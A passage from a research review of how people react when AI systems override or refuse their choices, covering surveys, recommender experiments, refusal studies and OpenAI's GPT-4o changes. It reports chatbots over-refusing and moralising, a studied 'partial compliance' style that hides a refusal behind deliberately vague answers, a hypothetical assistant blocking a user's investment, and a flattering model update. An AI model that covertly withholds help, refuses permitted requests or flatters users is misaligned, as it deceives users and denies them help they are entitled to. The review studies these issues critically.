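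An assistant could also check that she understands the facts. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (2026) argues that AI systems can check whether people have understood the key points before they choose. This is a reply to the philosopher Michael Kühler, who finds it hard to imagine a health app checking whether its users are autonomous enough to decide for themselves. The savings assistant might ask the woman how often such bets lose most of the money, and place the bet once she answers correctly. This would suit the many spectators in *Free to Fail?* who wanted the stakeholder to choose with the right odds in mind. But it might also feel like an exam, and a bank could effectively refuse the bet by making the questions hard enough.

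The gap between AI and human advisers may depend partly on presentation. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI* quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov on earlier research in which people were more likely to follow advice from a human than from AI, but the difference nearly disappeared when the AI seemed human. A company could therefore make its assistant's recommendations more welcome by giving it a name and a friendly manner, without giving users any more control.

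Wiesenfeld and Nov also point out that many people continue to use AI agents that make decisions for them, despite saying they prefer to keep control. The participants were judging hypothetical advisers, and convenience may matter more in practice. But a person who lets an agent choose a flight is willingly delegating the choice, which is little evidence of how they would react if the agent refused to book the flight to protect their savings.

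### Do people in other cultures want the same control?

Rochi and colleagues ran their surveys in Germany, and Harari and Amir's participants were American. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. They expected European Americans to see themselves as separate from their surroundings and in charge of them, and Chinese people to be more comfortable with surroundings that influence them. Each participant read about one future use of AI, such as managing a home or helping with education, and then chose between pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI. The shares below are inferred from the averages.

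| The ideal AI… | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has autonomy, rather than little autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| has spontaneity, rather than mainly doing preplanned tasks | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| interacts with people on its own terms, rather than on people's | 20% | 20% | 52% |
| has feelings and emotions, rather than none | 24% | 44% | 82% |

These large differences suggest that the strong preference for a passive AI may be partly specific to European Americans. Most Chinese respondents wanted an AI with some independence, and African Americans often fell between the two groups. Customers in Beijing might find a product attentive that customers in Boston would find overbearing.

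The groups differed much less when Ge and colleagues asked directly how important it is for people to control what the AI does. On a scale from 1 to 5, the published differences and overall average imply scores of about 4.2 for European Americans, 4.1 for African Americans and 3.7 for Chinese respondents. The Chinese score was significantly lower than the other two but still well above the midpoint. All three groups therefore considered human control important, even though three-quarters of the Chinese respondents wanted AI to have autonomy.

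Respondents could hold both views if they were picturing an AI that takes initiative but stops when someone tells it to. The Chinese respondents may have had a companion in mind. They rated a sense of connection with AI 1.2 points higher than European Americans did, and 59% wanted an AI that also needs care from people, compared with 17% of European Americans. Wanting a companion with its own personality does not necessarily mean wanting one that is allowed to lock up its owner's savings. The control question is also ambiguous, because "people" could mean the user, the company that runs the AI or society as a whole. A respondent who wants society to control AI might be content for it to overrule an individual.

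## Do people want AI to serve their ideal preferences?

Most of the machines discussed so far applied somebody else's standard, such as a doctor's or a manufacturer's. People might be more welcoming if the standard were their own. Many people have *ideal preferences*, or things they wish they wanted, that differ from their current preferences. For example, someone may be drawn to celebrity gossip but wish they were drawn to serious political reporting. An AI that served their ideal preferences would still steer them, but towards their own goal.

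### A recommender aimed at ideals

The best evidence that people would like AI to serve their ideal preferences comes from an experiment with news articles. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders, one for actual preferences and one for ideal preferences.

In an initial training study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts about news articles. They rated how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each article, on 100-point scales. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers trained models to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of 10 articles from their read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42.

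The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. They gave read-now and save-for-later answers for the 42 posts but were not asked about their ideals, which the models inferred. Each participant then received one of the remaining 10 articles: the one the models predicted they would most want to read, the one the models predicted they would most *ideally* want to read, or one picked at random. Both personalised recommenders beat the random one on every measure. The two would have chosen the same article for many people, so the comparison between them covers only the 2,504 participants for whom they differed.

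| Measure | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% | – |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 | 0.25 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 | 0.37 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | 0.20 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | 0.32 |
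| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | 0.10 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | 0.09 |

The ratings are out of 7. The last column is calculated from the published test statistics, assuming groups of equal size. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

Participants enjoyed the ideal-preference article less but felt better off for having read it. They also thought better of the company, which matters because people often resist a default if they suspect the seller chose it for profit. But they were only slightly more willing to use or pay for the service. The extra 35 cents a month was hypothetical, and almost half the participants in a pilot study would have paid nothing. A company that earns money from clicks might well prefer the other recommender.

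Participants had to read either the recommended article or one picked at random from the set of ten. Of the people offered their supposed ideal article, 60% chose the random one.

The researchers then made everyone read the recommended article, including those who had declined it, to avoid the bias that arises because people who choose an article are more likely to enjoy it. For those who had declined, this was a small override of their choice. The benefits of the ideal-preference article did not differ significantly between people who had chosen it and those who had declined it. Among people who had declined their article, those made to read an ideal-preference one were also more inclined to read similar articles in future than those made to read an actual-preference one.

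This is some of the best evidence that people can be glad of something they turned down, but it is weak support for overrides. The article took a few minutes to read, the researchers rather than the recommender imposed it, and they did not ask participants whether they minded.

### How demanding were the ideals?

The ideals in this experiment were easy to satisfy. When Khambatta and colleagues checked the recommenders on the training data, people rated the ideal-preference article about 15 points higher than the actual-preference one for how much they would ideally want to read it (65 against 50), and only about 4 points lower for how much they actually wanted to read it (52 against 57). Most people were therefore giving up very little, whereas the woman who wants to bet her savings on a cryptocurrency would be giving up something she wants badly.

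People also seem to agree more about what they should read than about what they want to read. If the researchers had given everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating, people would have rated it 65, compared with 68 for the article the model chose for them. Personalisation helped more with actual preferences, raising the rating from 52 to 59.

Agreement about ideals could make them easier to serve, because a designer would need to know less about each user. But people may agree partly because they repeat what they think they should want. The ideal-preference model favoured personal finance tips over a paternity scandal. A person can call finance tips ideal without learning anything or thinking hard, and might decide after a month's reflection that gossip is a good way to relax. Ideal preferences are therefore not the same as idealized values, although they may be evidence of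 them.

### Feeds in daily use

Nobody appears to have tested a recommender that serves users' ideal preferences on a live social media feed. The largest recent field test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), promoted the researchers' ideals instead. It used a browser extension to test changes to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some participants kept their normal feeds, and the others got one of five alternatives meant to reduce hostility between Republicans and Democrats or to inform people better, for example by adding news from reliable sources.

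On average, the new feeds slightly reduced political hostility. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.04 standard deviations, and their well-being did not measurably change. Experiences worsened most with the feeds that added news or showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. A feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility without making experiences significantly worse.

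So a feed can serve a social ideal without annoying its users much, but these users did not report the benefits that Khambatta's participants did, possibly because the ideals were not their own. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, and an individual user could easily miss effects this small.

Two smaller studies let people set the standard themselves. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. The participants designed a feed for a fictional user and found it more satisfying and higher in quality than one built to maximise engagement. But the researchers had selected people with this conflict, and the participants were judging their own work.

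Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted on the social network Bluesky. An AI then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for and which kinds of post would help or spoil it. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their original description, and 23% were neutral. People who revised their descriptions without an interviewer were split almost evenly between their original and revised feeds.

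An AI can therefore help people work out what they want by asking them, without overriding their stated choices. But if the system had replaced everyone's feed on the assumption that the more considered description was better, 29% of users would have ended up with a feed they liked less.

### From recommending to overriding

Several steps separate these recommenders from an AI that acts on idealized values. Researchers have tested people's reactions mainly to the early ones.

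| Step | Evidence on how people react |
|---|---|
| A machine infers someone's ideals and recommends accordingly | Khambatta and colleagues tested this for single news articles |
| A machine reshapes what someone sees for months | Stray and colleagues tested this, but with the researchers' ideals |
| A machine acts on an inferred ideal against what the person says now | None. Making people read an article they had declined comes closest |
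| A machine acts on values the person would reach only after long reflection | Answers to survey questions |

The later steps need much better predictions. In the training study, the model's top choice was among a person's own top three of the ten articles at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for random picks. That accuracy is good enough for a recommendation, which a reader can ignore, but it would be alarming in an assistant that moved someone's savings. Khambatta and colleagues expect technology companies to predict better with richer data, which seems likely.

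A less drastic system would let users state their ideals and would follow those instead of their clicks. Khambatta and colleagues suggest that users could ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, even if their clicks suggest otherwise. The system would then be following one preference the user had expressed over another. People might accept this far more readily than a system that overrode both with its own prediction, but the experiment didn't compare the two.

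### When people misdescribe what they want

Defenders of idealized values can point out that people are often wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed each of 50 people who handle email at work 15 pairs of imaginary emails, and asked which email in each pair they would rather have an AI help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine.

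When asked afterwards what mattered most to them, participants on average ranked urgency first. But an email's urgency had almost no correlation with how often people chose it, while effort had a strong one (about 0.6). A simple rule based on people's own rankings predicted their choices correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for a rule that gave all four features equal weight and 61.3% for one based on the pattern of their choices.

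These differences are modest. Participants ranked effort only just behind urgency (average ranks of 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, where 1 is most important). The researchers also seem to have taken the weights for the best rule from the same choices it had to predict, which would inflate its measured accuracy. But the general finding is plausible. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) notes that people usually know which option they prefer but often can't tell how they arrived at that preference.

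Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found something similar with real money. In their experiment, 267 Americans chose between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. An AI given a person's past choices correctly predicted 74% of their later ones, compared with 71% for an AI given only the written instructions and 65% for one given no information about the person.

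Both studies give reasons to doubt people's explanations of what they want, but no reason to doubt their choices, because the researchers used those choices as the correct answers. An assistant that learned from these studies would therefore give more weight to what people select than to what they say, and would have no grounds for overriding both. The findings also make idealization harder, since Khambatta's models learned about ideals from people's descriptions of what they would ideally want, which could be as unreliable as the rankings of urgency and effort.

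The studies also don't show that people accept correction. In the email study, nobody told participants that they had misjudged themselves, and no assistant acted on their choices instead of their rankings. Someone who learned of the discrepancy might find it interesting and change their settings, but they might equally well be irritated by an assistant that kept ignoring their settings and following their past choices.

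Ellis and Huang asked participants to choose which of the two AIs should make decisions for them. Among people for whom one AI was more accurate, 56% picked that one, which is not significantly better than guessing. So people may not be able to tell which AI predicts them more accurately. If so, accurate predictions may not be enough to earn trust, and people could trust an AI that predicts them poorly.

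### Ideals for society

Idealized values include what people want for society as well as for themselves. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States in March 2024. Respondents rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

| Feature | United States | Germany |
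|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Has safeguards against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reduces bias, to treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encourages positive values and shows an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

In both countries, people cared most about accuracy and safety and least about aspirational content. Americans rated the other three features higher than Germans did, but the two groups' ratings of aspirational content did not differ significantly after accounting for differences such as age and AI use. Greater use of AI in the United States therefore doesn't seem to have increased support for AI that promotes a better society.

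The low ratings may reflect indifference rather than opposition, and they are still slightly above the midpoint of 4. Respondents also weren't told whose values the AI would promote. Those who imagined their own could have welcomed the idea, while others may have pictured a technology company lecturing them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that hesitation about aspirational content may come from worries about legitimacy and ideological overreach, but they did not ask about these worries.

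Safety is also a moral goal, and its popularity suggests that people are comfortable with an AI that follows widely shared rules against harm, but less enthusiastic about one that tries to improve them or their society. An AI acting on idealized values might do both.

### Asking people directly

At least one survey has asked whether AI should do what people would want after long reflection. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Landgrebe, Barnes and Hobbhahn (2023) recruited 1,000 Americans online and described three very intelligent AIs: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. They asked about five ways of deciding the AI's instructions. For these, they asked how such an AI should be designed and how much respondents would trust it.

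One of the options was for the AI to do what it believes its users would do "if they had a very long time to think about it". This is close to the personal version of idealized values, and people rated it fairly well. *Aligned with who?* (2023), a summary of the survey, lists the options in order of popularity:

1. Consider many possible outcomes and do what the AI believes is best for society.
2. Ask a wide range of people what they prefer, or do what users would do after a very long time to think. These two were roughly tied.
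3. Follow the values of the people using the AI.
4. Follow whatever instructions the company that made it wants.

People seem to prefer an AI that follows its users' reflective judgment to one that follows their present values, but this preference may not extend to personal decisions. Landgrebe and colleagues report that following users' values was popular until the AI became a government adviser. Many respondents could reasonably want a politician's AI to look beyond that politician's values while wanting their own assistant to do as it is told.

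The survey also gave respondents little reason to worry that the AI would mispredict their ideal preferences. Two of the three descriptions called the AI "extremely wise", and all three called it "very good at fulfilling the intent" of its instructions. The sample requests included career advice and buying furniture. Someone who asks which career to choose hasn't yet stated a choice, so an AI that predicts what they would choose on reflection overrides nothing. The survey did not ask what the AI should do if a user had already made a decision and it predicted that they would later disagree with it.

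An earlier survey in the same series suggests that support for moral reflection depends heavily on who does it. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked people about ways to settle moral disagreements, such as democracy, expert debate or thinking for a very long time, in a future society of wise and well-meaning decision-makers. Respondents agreed with these methods much less when the decision-makers were AIs than when they were humans, although the survey described both as superhumanly intelligent and well-intentioned. They also agreed less when the method led to the opposite of their own view on abortion, or when the decision-makers had different morals or politics from theirs.

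*Aligned with who?* expresses uncertainty about how to reconcile this with the popularity of letting an AI judge what is best for society. But the two surveys asked different things. In the later one, respondents compared instructions for an AI that already existed and would obey. In the earlier one, they considered a society in which AIs made all the decisions. People can think reflection is a good instruction to give a machine and still not want machines in charge. The answers about abortion are more troubling for idealized values, because *Aligned with who?* also notes that people expected every method to end up agreeing with them. Some of the support for reflection may therefore come from people who assume it will prove them right.

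Surveys like these also record quick reactions to an unfamiliar idea. Landgrebe and colleagues needed five trial versions before participants understood what kind of AI the survey meant. Open-ended questions have the same limitation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries would give an AI, and treats their answers as "top of mind" preferences rather than considered ones. A better survey would give people time to discuss a specific conflict, such as the woman who insists on her bet when the assistant predicts she will regret it, and then ask whose judgment should prevail.

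## How do people react when a chatbot refuses a request?

When a chatbot refuses a request, such as one for a threatening letter, it blocks the user's stated choice, usually to protect someone else or uphold a moral principle rather than for the user's own good. This is probably the most common way machines override people's choices on moral grounds today. Researchers can study it with people who know the product, whereas respondents to surveys about extremely wise AI have to imagine a machine they have never used.

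### Five responses to the same request

In the most detailed experiment, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to make eight requests each, which gave 3,840 evaluations. The requests looked innocent, such as asking for classic jokes or how to light a fire without matches, but the motive that participants had to adopt varied. For the fire, they were either preparing for a camping trip or planning a crime and wanting to burn the evidence.

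The researchers had prepared five kinds of response to every request:

- *Full compliance* answered the question completely.
- *Partial compliance* gave vague, general information without saying that anything was missing.
- *Redirection* declined but offered related, safer information.
- *Explanation-based refusal* declined and gave a reason.
- *Direct refusal* just declined.

Some participants received full answers when their motive was harmless and one of the other four responses when it was harmful. For the rest, this was reversed. Participants rated each response on seven-point scales immediately after receiving it. The averages below are calculated from the published regression results.

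| Response | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, harmful motive | Ethically appropriate, harmless motive | Ethically appropriate, harmful motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

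The form of the response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the motive explained 0.04%. Partial compliance did much better than any open refusal. Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and a partial answer by 1.11.

Participants did take some account of why they were asking, but the figure for the motive is tiny because two effects cancelled out. A harmful motive made full answers seem slightly less appropriate and open refusals more appropriate, with the rating for direct refusals rising by a full point. Zheng and colleagues write that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones, but the terms of their regression, added together, imply the opposite for all three kinds of open refusal.

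Participants playing people with harmful motives were happiest when the chatbot gave them everything they asked for, and they rated this as more ethical than refusing. But someone pretending to be a blackmailer can truthfully report that a blackmailer would be satisfied. The researchers also screened every response to make sure it contained nothing harmful, so a participant could reasonably call a list of classic jokes appropriate while disapproving of the person who wanted it. The experiment therefore can't show how people would feel about a chatbot that gave real help with a crime.

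### A refusal that doesn't look like one

Partial compliance did well partly because it conceals that the chatbot is withholding help. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and they call the result an illusion of compliance. Their instructions for generating these responses prohibited any statement that the chatbot was refusing or holding back.

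The ratings suggest that partial answers hid the chatbot's refusal fairly well. Participants rated partial answers 1.34 points lower than full answers on compliance, while they rated direct refusals 4.18 points lower. They also rated how open the chatbot seemed about deciding what to disclose. Partial answers averaged about 4.4 on this measure, and refusals that gave a reason averaged about 4.3. So a chatbot that concealed its refusal seemed at least as transparent as one that refused openly and explained why.

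A calm reaction is hard to count as acceptance of a refusal if the user thought the chatbot had given a mediocre answer. That user has judged the chatbot's competence and hasn't considered whether it was entitled to withhold something. As with the budget app that hid a restriction, calm users may not have noticed the refusal.

Zheng and colleagues argue that partial compliance acknowledges the user's autonomy while keeping the answer safe. Their argument would be more convincing if users knew that the chatbot was only partly complying. A user who knows that a chatbot is withholding details can look elsewhere, argue, or decide that the details don't matter, but one who believes the vague answer is the best available may stop looking. The concealment also denies users with innocent motives, who had no reason to expect a refusal, the chance to clear up a misunderstanding.

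A chatbot that partially complies could be honest about it by giving the general information and saying that it is leaving out the details because they could be dangerous. None of the five responses did this. Redirection came closest, and its satisfaction scores were well over a point lower than those for partial compliance. Redirection may have scored lower because it admitted to a refusal, but it also gave people information on a neighbouring topic instead of the one they had asked about. An experiment that added a sentence disclosing the omission to the partial answers would show how much of their popularity depends on concealing it.

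A refusal is also harder to hide when someone asks for an action. If the savings assistant answered the woman's order with general remarks about cryptocurrency and never placed the bet, she would find out as soon as she checked her balance, and she would then object to the pretence as well as the refusal.

### Refusals in general and refusals of one's own requests

After the ratings, Zheng and colleagues asked the same participants which kinds of request chatbots should refuse. The options were requests that lead to offensive language, involve dangerous or sensitive topics, violate privacy, or produce false information. On average, participants chose more than one. So people who had just given low ratings to the refusals they received still supported refusals as a policy.

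These answers may be consistent with each other. The policy question described plainly objectionable requests, such as asking for a private individual's address, while the experiment used requests like "What is the best way to gather someone's family history?" A participant can want chatbots to protect privacy and still dislike one that won't discuss family trees. The policy question also probably made people think of other users, such as scammers, whereas the ratings were about a request they had just made themselves.

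After each response in the experiment, participants also said how far the chatbot *should* have complied, given their motive. Their satisfaction and frustration were more weakly linked to these answers than to their ratings of how far it *did* comply. It seems people can think a chatbot ought to refuse and still be annoyed when it does.

Neither polls nor satisfaction ratings measure whether people think a chatbot's refusal is legitimate. Poll respondents say what chatbots should do in general, while users rate how they feel about one response. A company that trains its chatbot on satisfaction ratings would gradually remove refusals that its own users support, and a regulator who relies on polls would overestimate how patiently people will put up with the same refusals. Researchers could measure perceived legitimacy better by asking people who had just been refused whether the chatbot had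 the right to refuse them, and then whether it would have had the right to refuse a stranger who made the same request. If people supported refusing strangers much more than refusing themselves, their general support for refusals would seem to reflect a wish to restrain others more than a principle.

People's answers about policy are not clearly more considered than their frustration at a refusal. Ticking a box about privacy violations takes no more reflection than rating a refusal, and it is easy to support a restriction that one expects to affect only other people. Frustration can also be informative, since a camper who can't get advice on lighting a fire learns that the policy will sometimes affect people like them, which someone ticking a box may not have thought of. The news experiment gives some support to defenders of idealized values, who might treat the policy answers as considered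 views and the frustration as a passing mood. People in that experiment enjoyed one kind of article and felt better off after reading another.

### How much of the dislike is about getting no answer?

People dislike refusals even when no moral judgement is involved. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans a chatbot's responses to 18 questions on topics such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct and others false. Most participants also saw the chatbot say a few times that it was unable to answer.

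Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, then with the false ones, and least satisfied with the refusals. They preferred the false answers to refusals despite rating the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with unexplained refusals was about 1.2, close to the lowest score. Participants who received no refusals averaged about 3.4, even though half the answers they saw were false.

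Much of the anger at moral refusals may be frustration at not getting an answer. If that is the main complaint, people object more to the machine's failure to be useful than to its right to judge them, and a safe alternative that met the same need could satisfy them. A direct test would have a chatbot decline the same question either for lack of information or on moral grounds. Any extra dislike in the second case would be a reaction to the moral judgement.

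Nahar and colleagues also found that participants rated a chatbot's answers as about equally accurate whether it admitted it couldn't answer some questions or always answered. By analogy, a savings assistant that blocks one terrible bet may not earn extra trust for the transactions it allows. However, the experiment lasted only about a quarter of an hour, and nobody found out afterwards that a refusal had saved them from a mistake.

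Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type in their own requests, see responses from two models, and pick the one they prefer. Users were much less likely to choose a response that refused on ethical grounds than an ordinary answer. The difference was smaller when the request was highly sensitive and when the refusal was more detailed.

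Chatbot Arena users were not playing assigned roles, such as a camper or a criminal, so their reactions are a useful check on the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. In both studies, people disliked refusals, though somewhat less when there was a good reason to refuse. But the Chatbot Arena results may exaggerate this dislike, because a refusal often appears next to another model's answer, which shows the user what the cautious model withheld. Some users presumably also make provocative requests just to see which model complies. Someone using a single chatbot, with no other answer to compare, might be more forgiving, or at least have less to be angry about.

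### Reasons and lectures

People's reactions to a refusal depend partly on how the chatbot words it. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on requests beyond the model's technical abilities and the other on requests that its social policies ruled out. Participants found brief refusals with no reason the most frustrating, and also less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked a diverting style, which steered them towards something else.

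Zheng and colleagues borrowed three of their response types from this work and also found that bare refusals did worst. Redirection did less well in their experiment. It satisfied people about as much as an explanation did and far less than a full answer, though it may still be the best way to refuse.

Explanations seem to lose their effect with repetition. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a short reason, such as that the chatbot had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when two of the 18 responses were refusals. When four were refusals, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Even at 1.91, people were dissatisfied. Crime novelists, nurses and others who often ask about subjects a chatbot handles cautiously would soon have heard all the reasons it gives.

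Chatbots also tend to explain moral refusals differently. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, the linguist Michele Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language chatbots use to refuse "unsafe" requests. The chatbots typically apologised first but then passed judgement, telling the user what was "important" and what was "not appropriate". On this reading, the chatbot both withholds an answer and tells the user which values a decent person would hold.

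Apologies in chatbot refusals have become rare. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used another model to classify the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0 and 4%. The table shows the reasons that all 16 models gave.

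| Reason for refusing | Share of refusals | Where it places responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% | On the user's request |
| None | 23% | Unclear |
| The model's rules or policies | 6% | On the company |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% | On the model's limitations |

Li and colleagues studied the models' wording, not users' reactions, so it is unclear which of these reasons people would accept most readily. "I'm not allowed to" doesn't accuse the user of anything, but it can sound arbitrary and make people resent the company. "This would hurt someone" gives the user a reason to weigh, but it comes from a machine that few Americans believe can tell right from wrong. Moral reasons may also be particularly insulting when the chatbot has misunderstood the request. The camper who wants advice on lighting a fire doesn't get it and is also treated as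 a possible arsonist. The insult could cause reactance, as could the lost option.

How a chatbot refuses matters more when the user is in distress. Li and colleagues found that models showed more sympathy in reply to requests about suicide and self-harm than to other requests, but about 40% of their refusals still described what the user wanted as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, and people in this situation may already feel ashamed. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including users and mental health professionals, about refusals in mental health support. They describe a refusal as an experience with several phases. Most of these experiments collected a rating seconds after one reply, so they would miss what the person did next, such as rephrasing the request, finding a human to talk to, or giving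 up on asking for help.

### Too strict or too agreeable

Experiments present participants with refusals, so they can't show how much refusals bother users compared with other concerns. Open-ended questions are more useful for that. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports interviews with 80,508 users of Claude, the company's chatbot, in 159 countries. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, which included a question about how AI might develop in ways that went against people's values. Claude also sorted the answers, and each person could raise several concerns.

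In the interviews, 11.7% of people worried that AI was too restricted, for instance by paternalistic filters or blocks on legitimate uses. Another concern, raised by 10.8%, was that AI was too agreeable and would encourage people's delusions instead of challenging them. Loss of human autonomy worried 21.9%. The most common worry was unreliability, at 26.7%.

All of these people were active users of the company's own product. The sample excluded anyone who had left Claude because it refused too much, which would lower the figure for over-restriction. But heavy users meet more refusals than most people and may have more to complain about. The percentages are better read as a sign of which concerns come to mind among enthusiasts than as estimates for the public.

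A chatbot that argued more and refused less might please many of the people who make the first two complaints, that AI is too agreeable and that it is too restricted. Those who find it too agreeable mostly seem to want it to disagree with them. One American said that Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of the person's family and should have been more critical. Those who find it too restricted object to being blocked. A chatbot can criticise a user's plan and then help with it anyway, which is a soft intervention. This would not please everyone, since the users who protested over GPT-4o were defending a model that others considered too flattering.

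The worry about autonomy also went beyond refusals to include AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and employers or governments forcing AI on everyone. A Japanese student complained that Claude seemed to be the one drawing the line, to the point where the student's opinions no longer felt like their own. Someone with this worry might welcome a refusal, because it at least makes the machine's influence visible and leaves the person to rely on their own judgement.

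In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 11% of respondents mentioned guardrails, the rules that make a chatbot refuse or soften its answers. Of those respondents, 65% wanted guardrails, 23% rejected them, and 11% had mixed feelings. The researchers count guardrails among the most controversial features in their data. Supporters spoke of preventing harm, while opponents called them censorship or complained of "watered down" answers.

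The division involves fewer people than those percentages suggest. Only 38 respondents rejected guardrails outright, about 2.5% of the whole sample, while 21% asked for AI to keep people safe from danger. But the 89% who didn't mention guardrails in their two-to-five-sentence answers weren't necessarily endorsing them. Most had probably never thought about the matter, and some might have held strong views if a chatbot had recently refused them. The coding also required much judgement, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately.

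The respondents with mixed feelings are the most helpful to people designing refusals, because they described what had gone wrong. Some had seen a chatbot flag their own fiction as harmful. One was frustrated when a model declined to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Others wanted to adjust how strict the AI was, or hoped it would be wise enough to recognise what they really intended. This last hope is close to what idealized values are meant to offer, but these users wanted the AI to understand them so that it would stop refusing.

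Many in this group suggested that guardrails should give a warning that users can override, a compromise similar to one proposed by some respondents to the care-robot poll. This suits requests that put only the user at risk, but it offers little protection to other people, since a blackmailer would override the warning. Across the whole preferences study, 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position or tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Some of them might object even to a warning if it contained more opinion than fact.

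## What happened when OpenAI overrode users' choice of model?

In August 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, took away users' choice of which AI model to talk to. This affected every request, while a chatbot's refusal usually affects only one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a popular model, then restored it, began diverting sensitive messages to other models, and finally retired it. Users protested throughout, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Their posts show how people reacted to real overrides in a product they used every day, but they represent only the people who cared enough to post.

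### Removal, routing and retirement

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days after its release in May 2024. Many users liked its warm manner, although in April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made it too flattering. On 7 August 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. It may have expected them to be pleased, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that year, "We hate the model picker as much as you do" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs*). Thousands of users complained within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

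Within weeks, OpenAI announced another override. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, it said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which takes longer to think before it answers. This would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected", for example when OpenAI's system detected acute distress. Later that month, users complained that other models were answering messages they had sent to GPT-4o. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a safety system that switched models temporarily, for individual messages. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

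On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February.

| Event | Reason OpenAI gave | Warning | Way to keep using GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, August 2025 | GPT-5 was its most advanced model | Little or none | None for most users until OpenAI restored it |
| Routing, September 2025 | People in distress would get better replies | A blog post some weeks earlier | None for messages that the system flagged |
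| Retirement, February 2026 | Newer models had improved, and only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day | 15 days | None in ChatGPT for ordinary users, though developers could still reach an older version |

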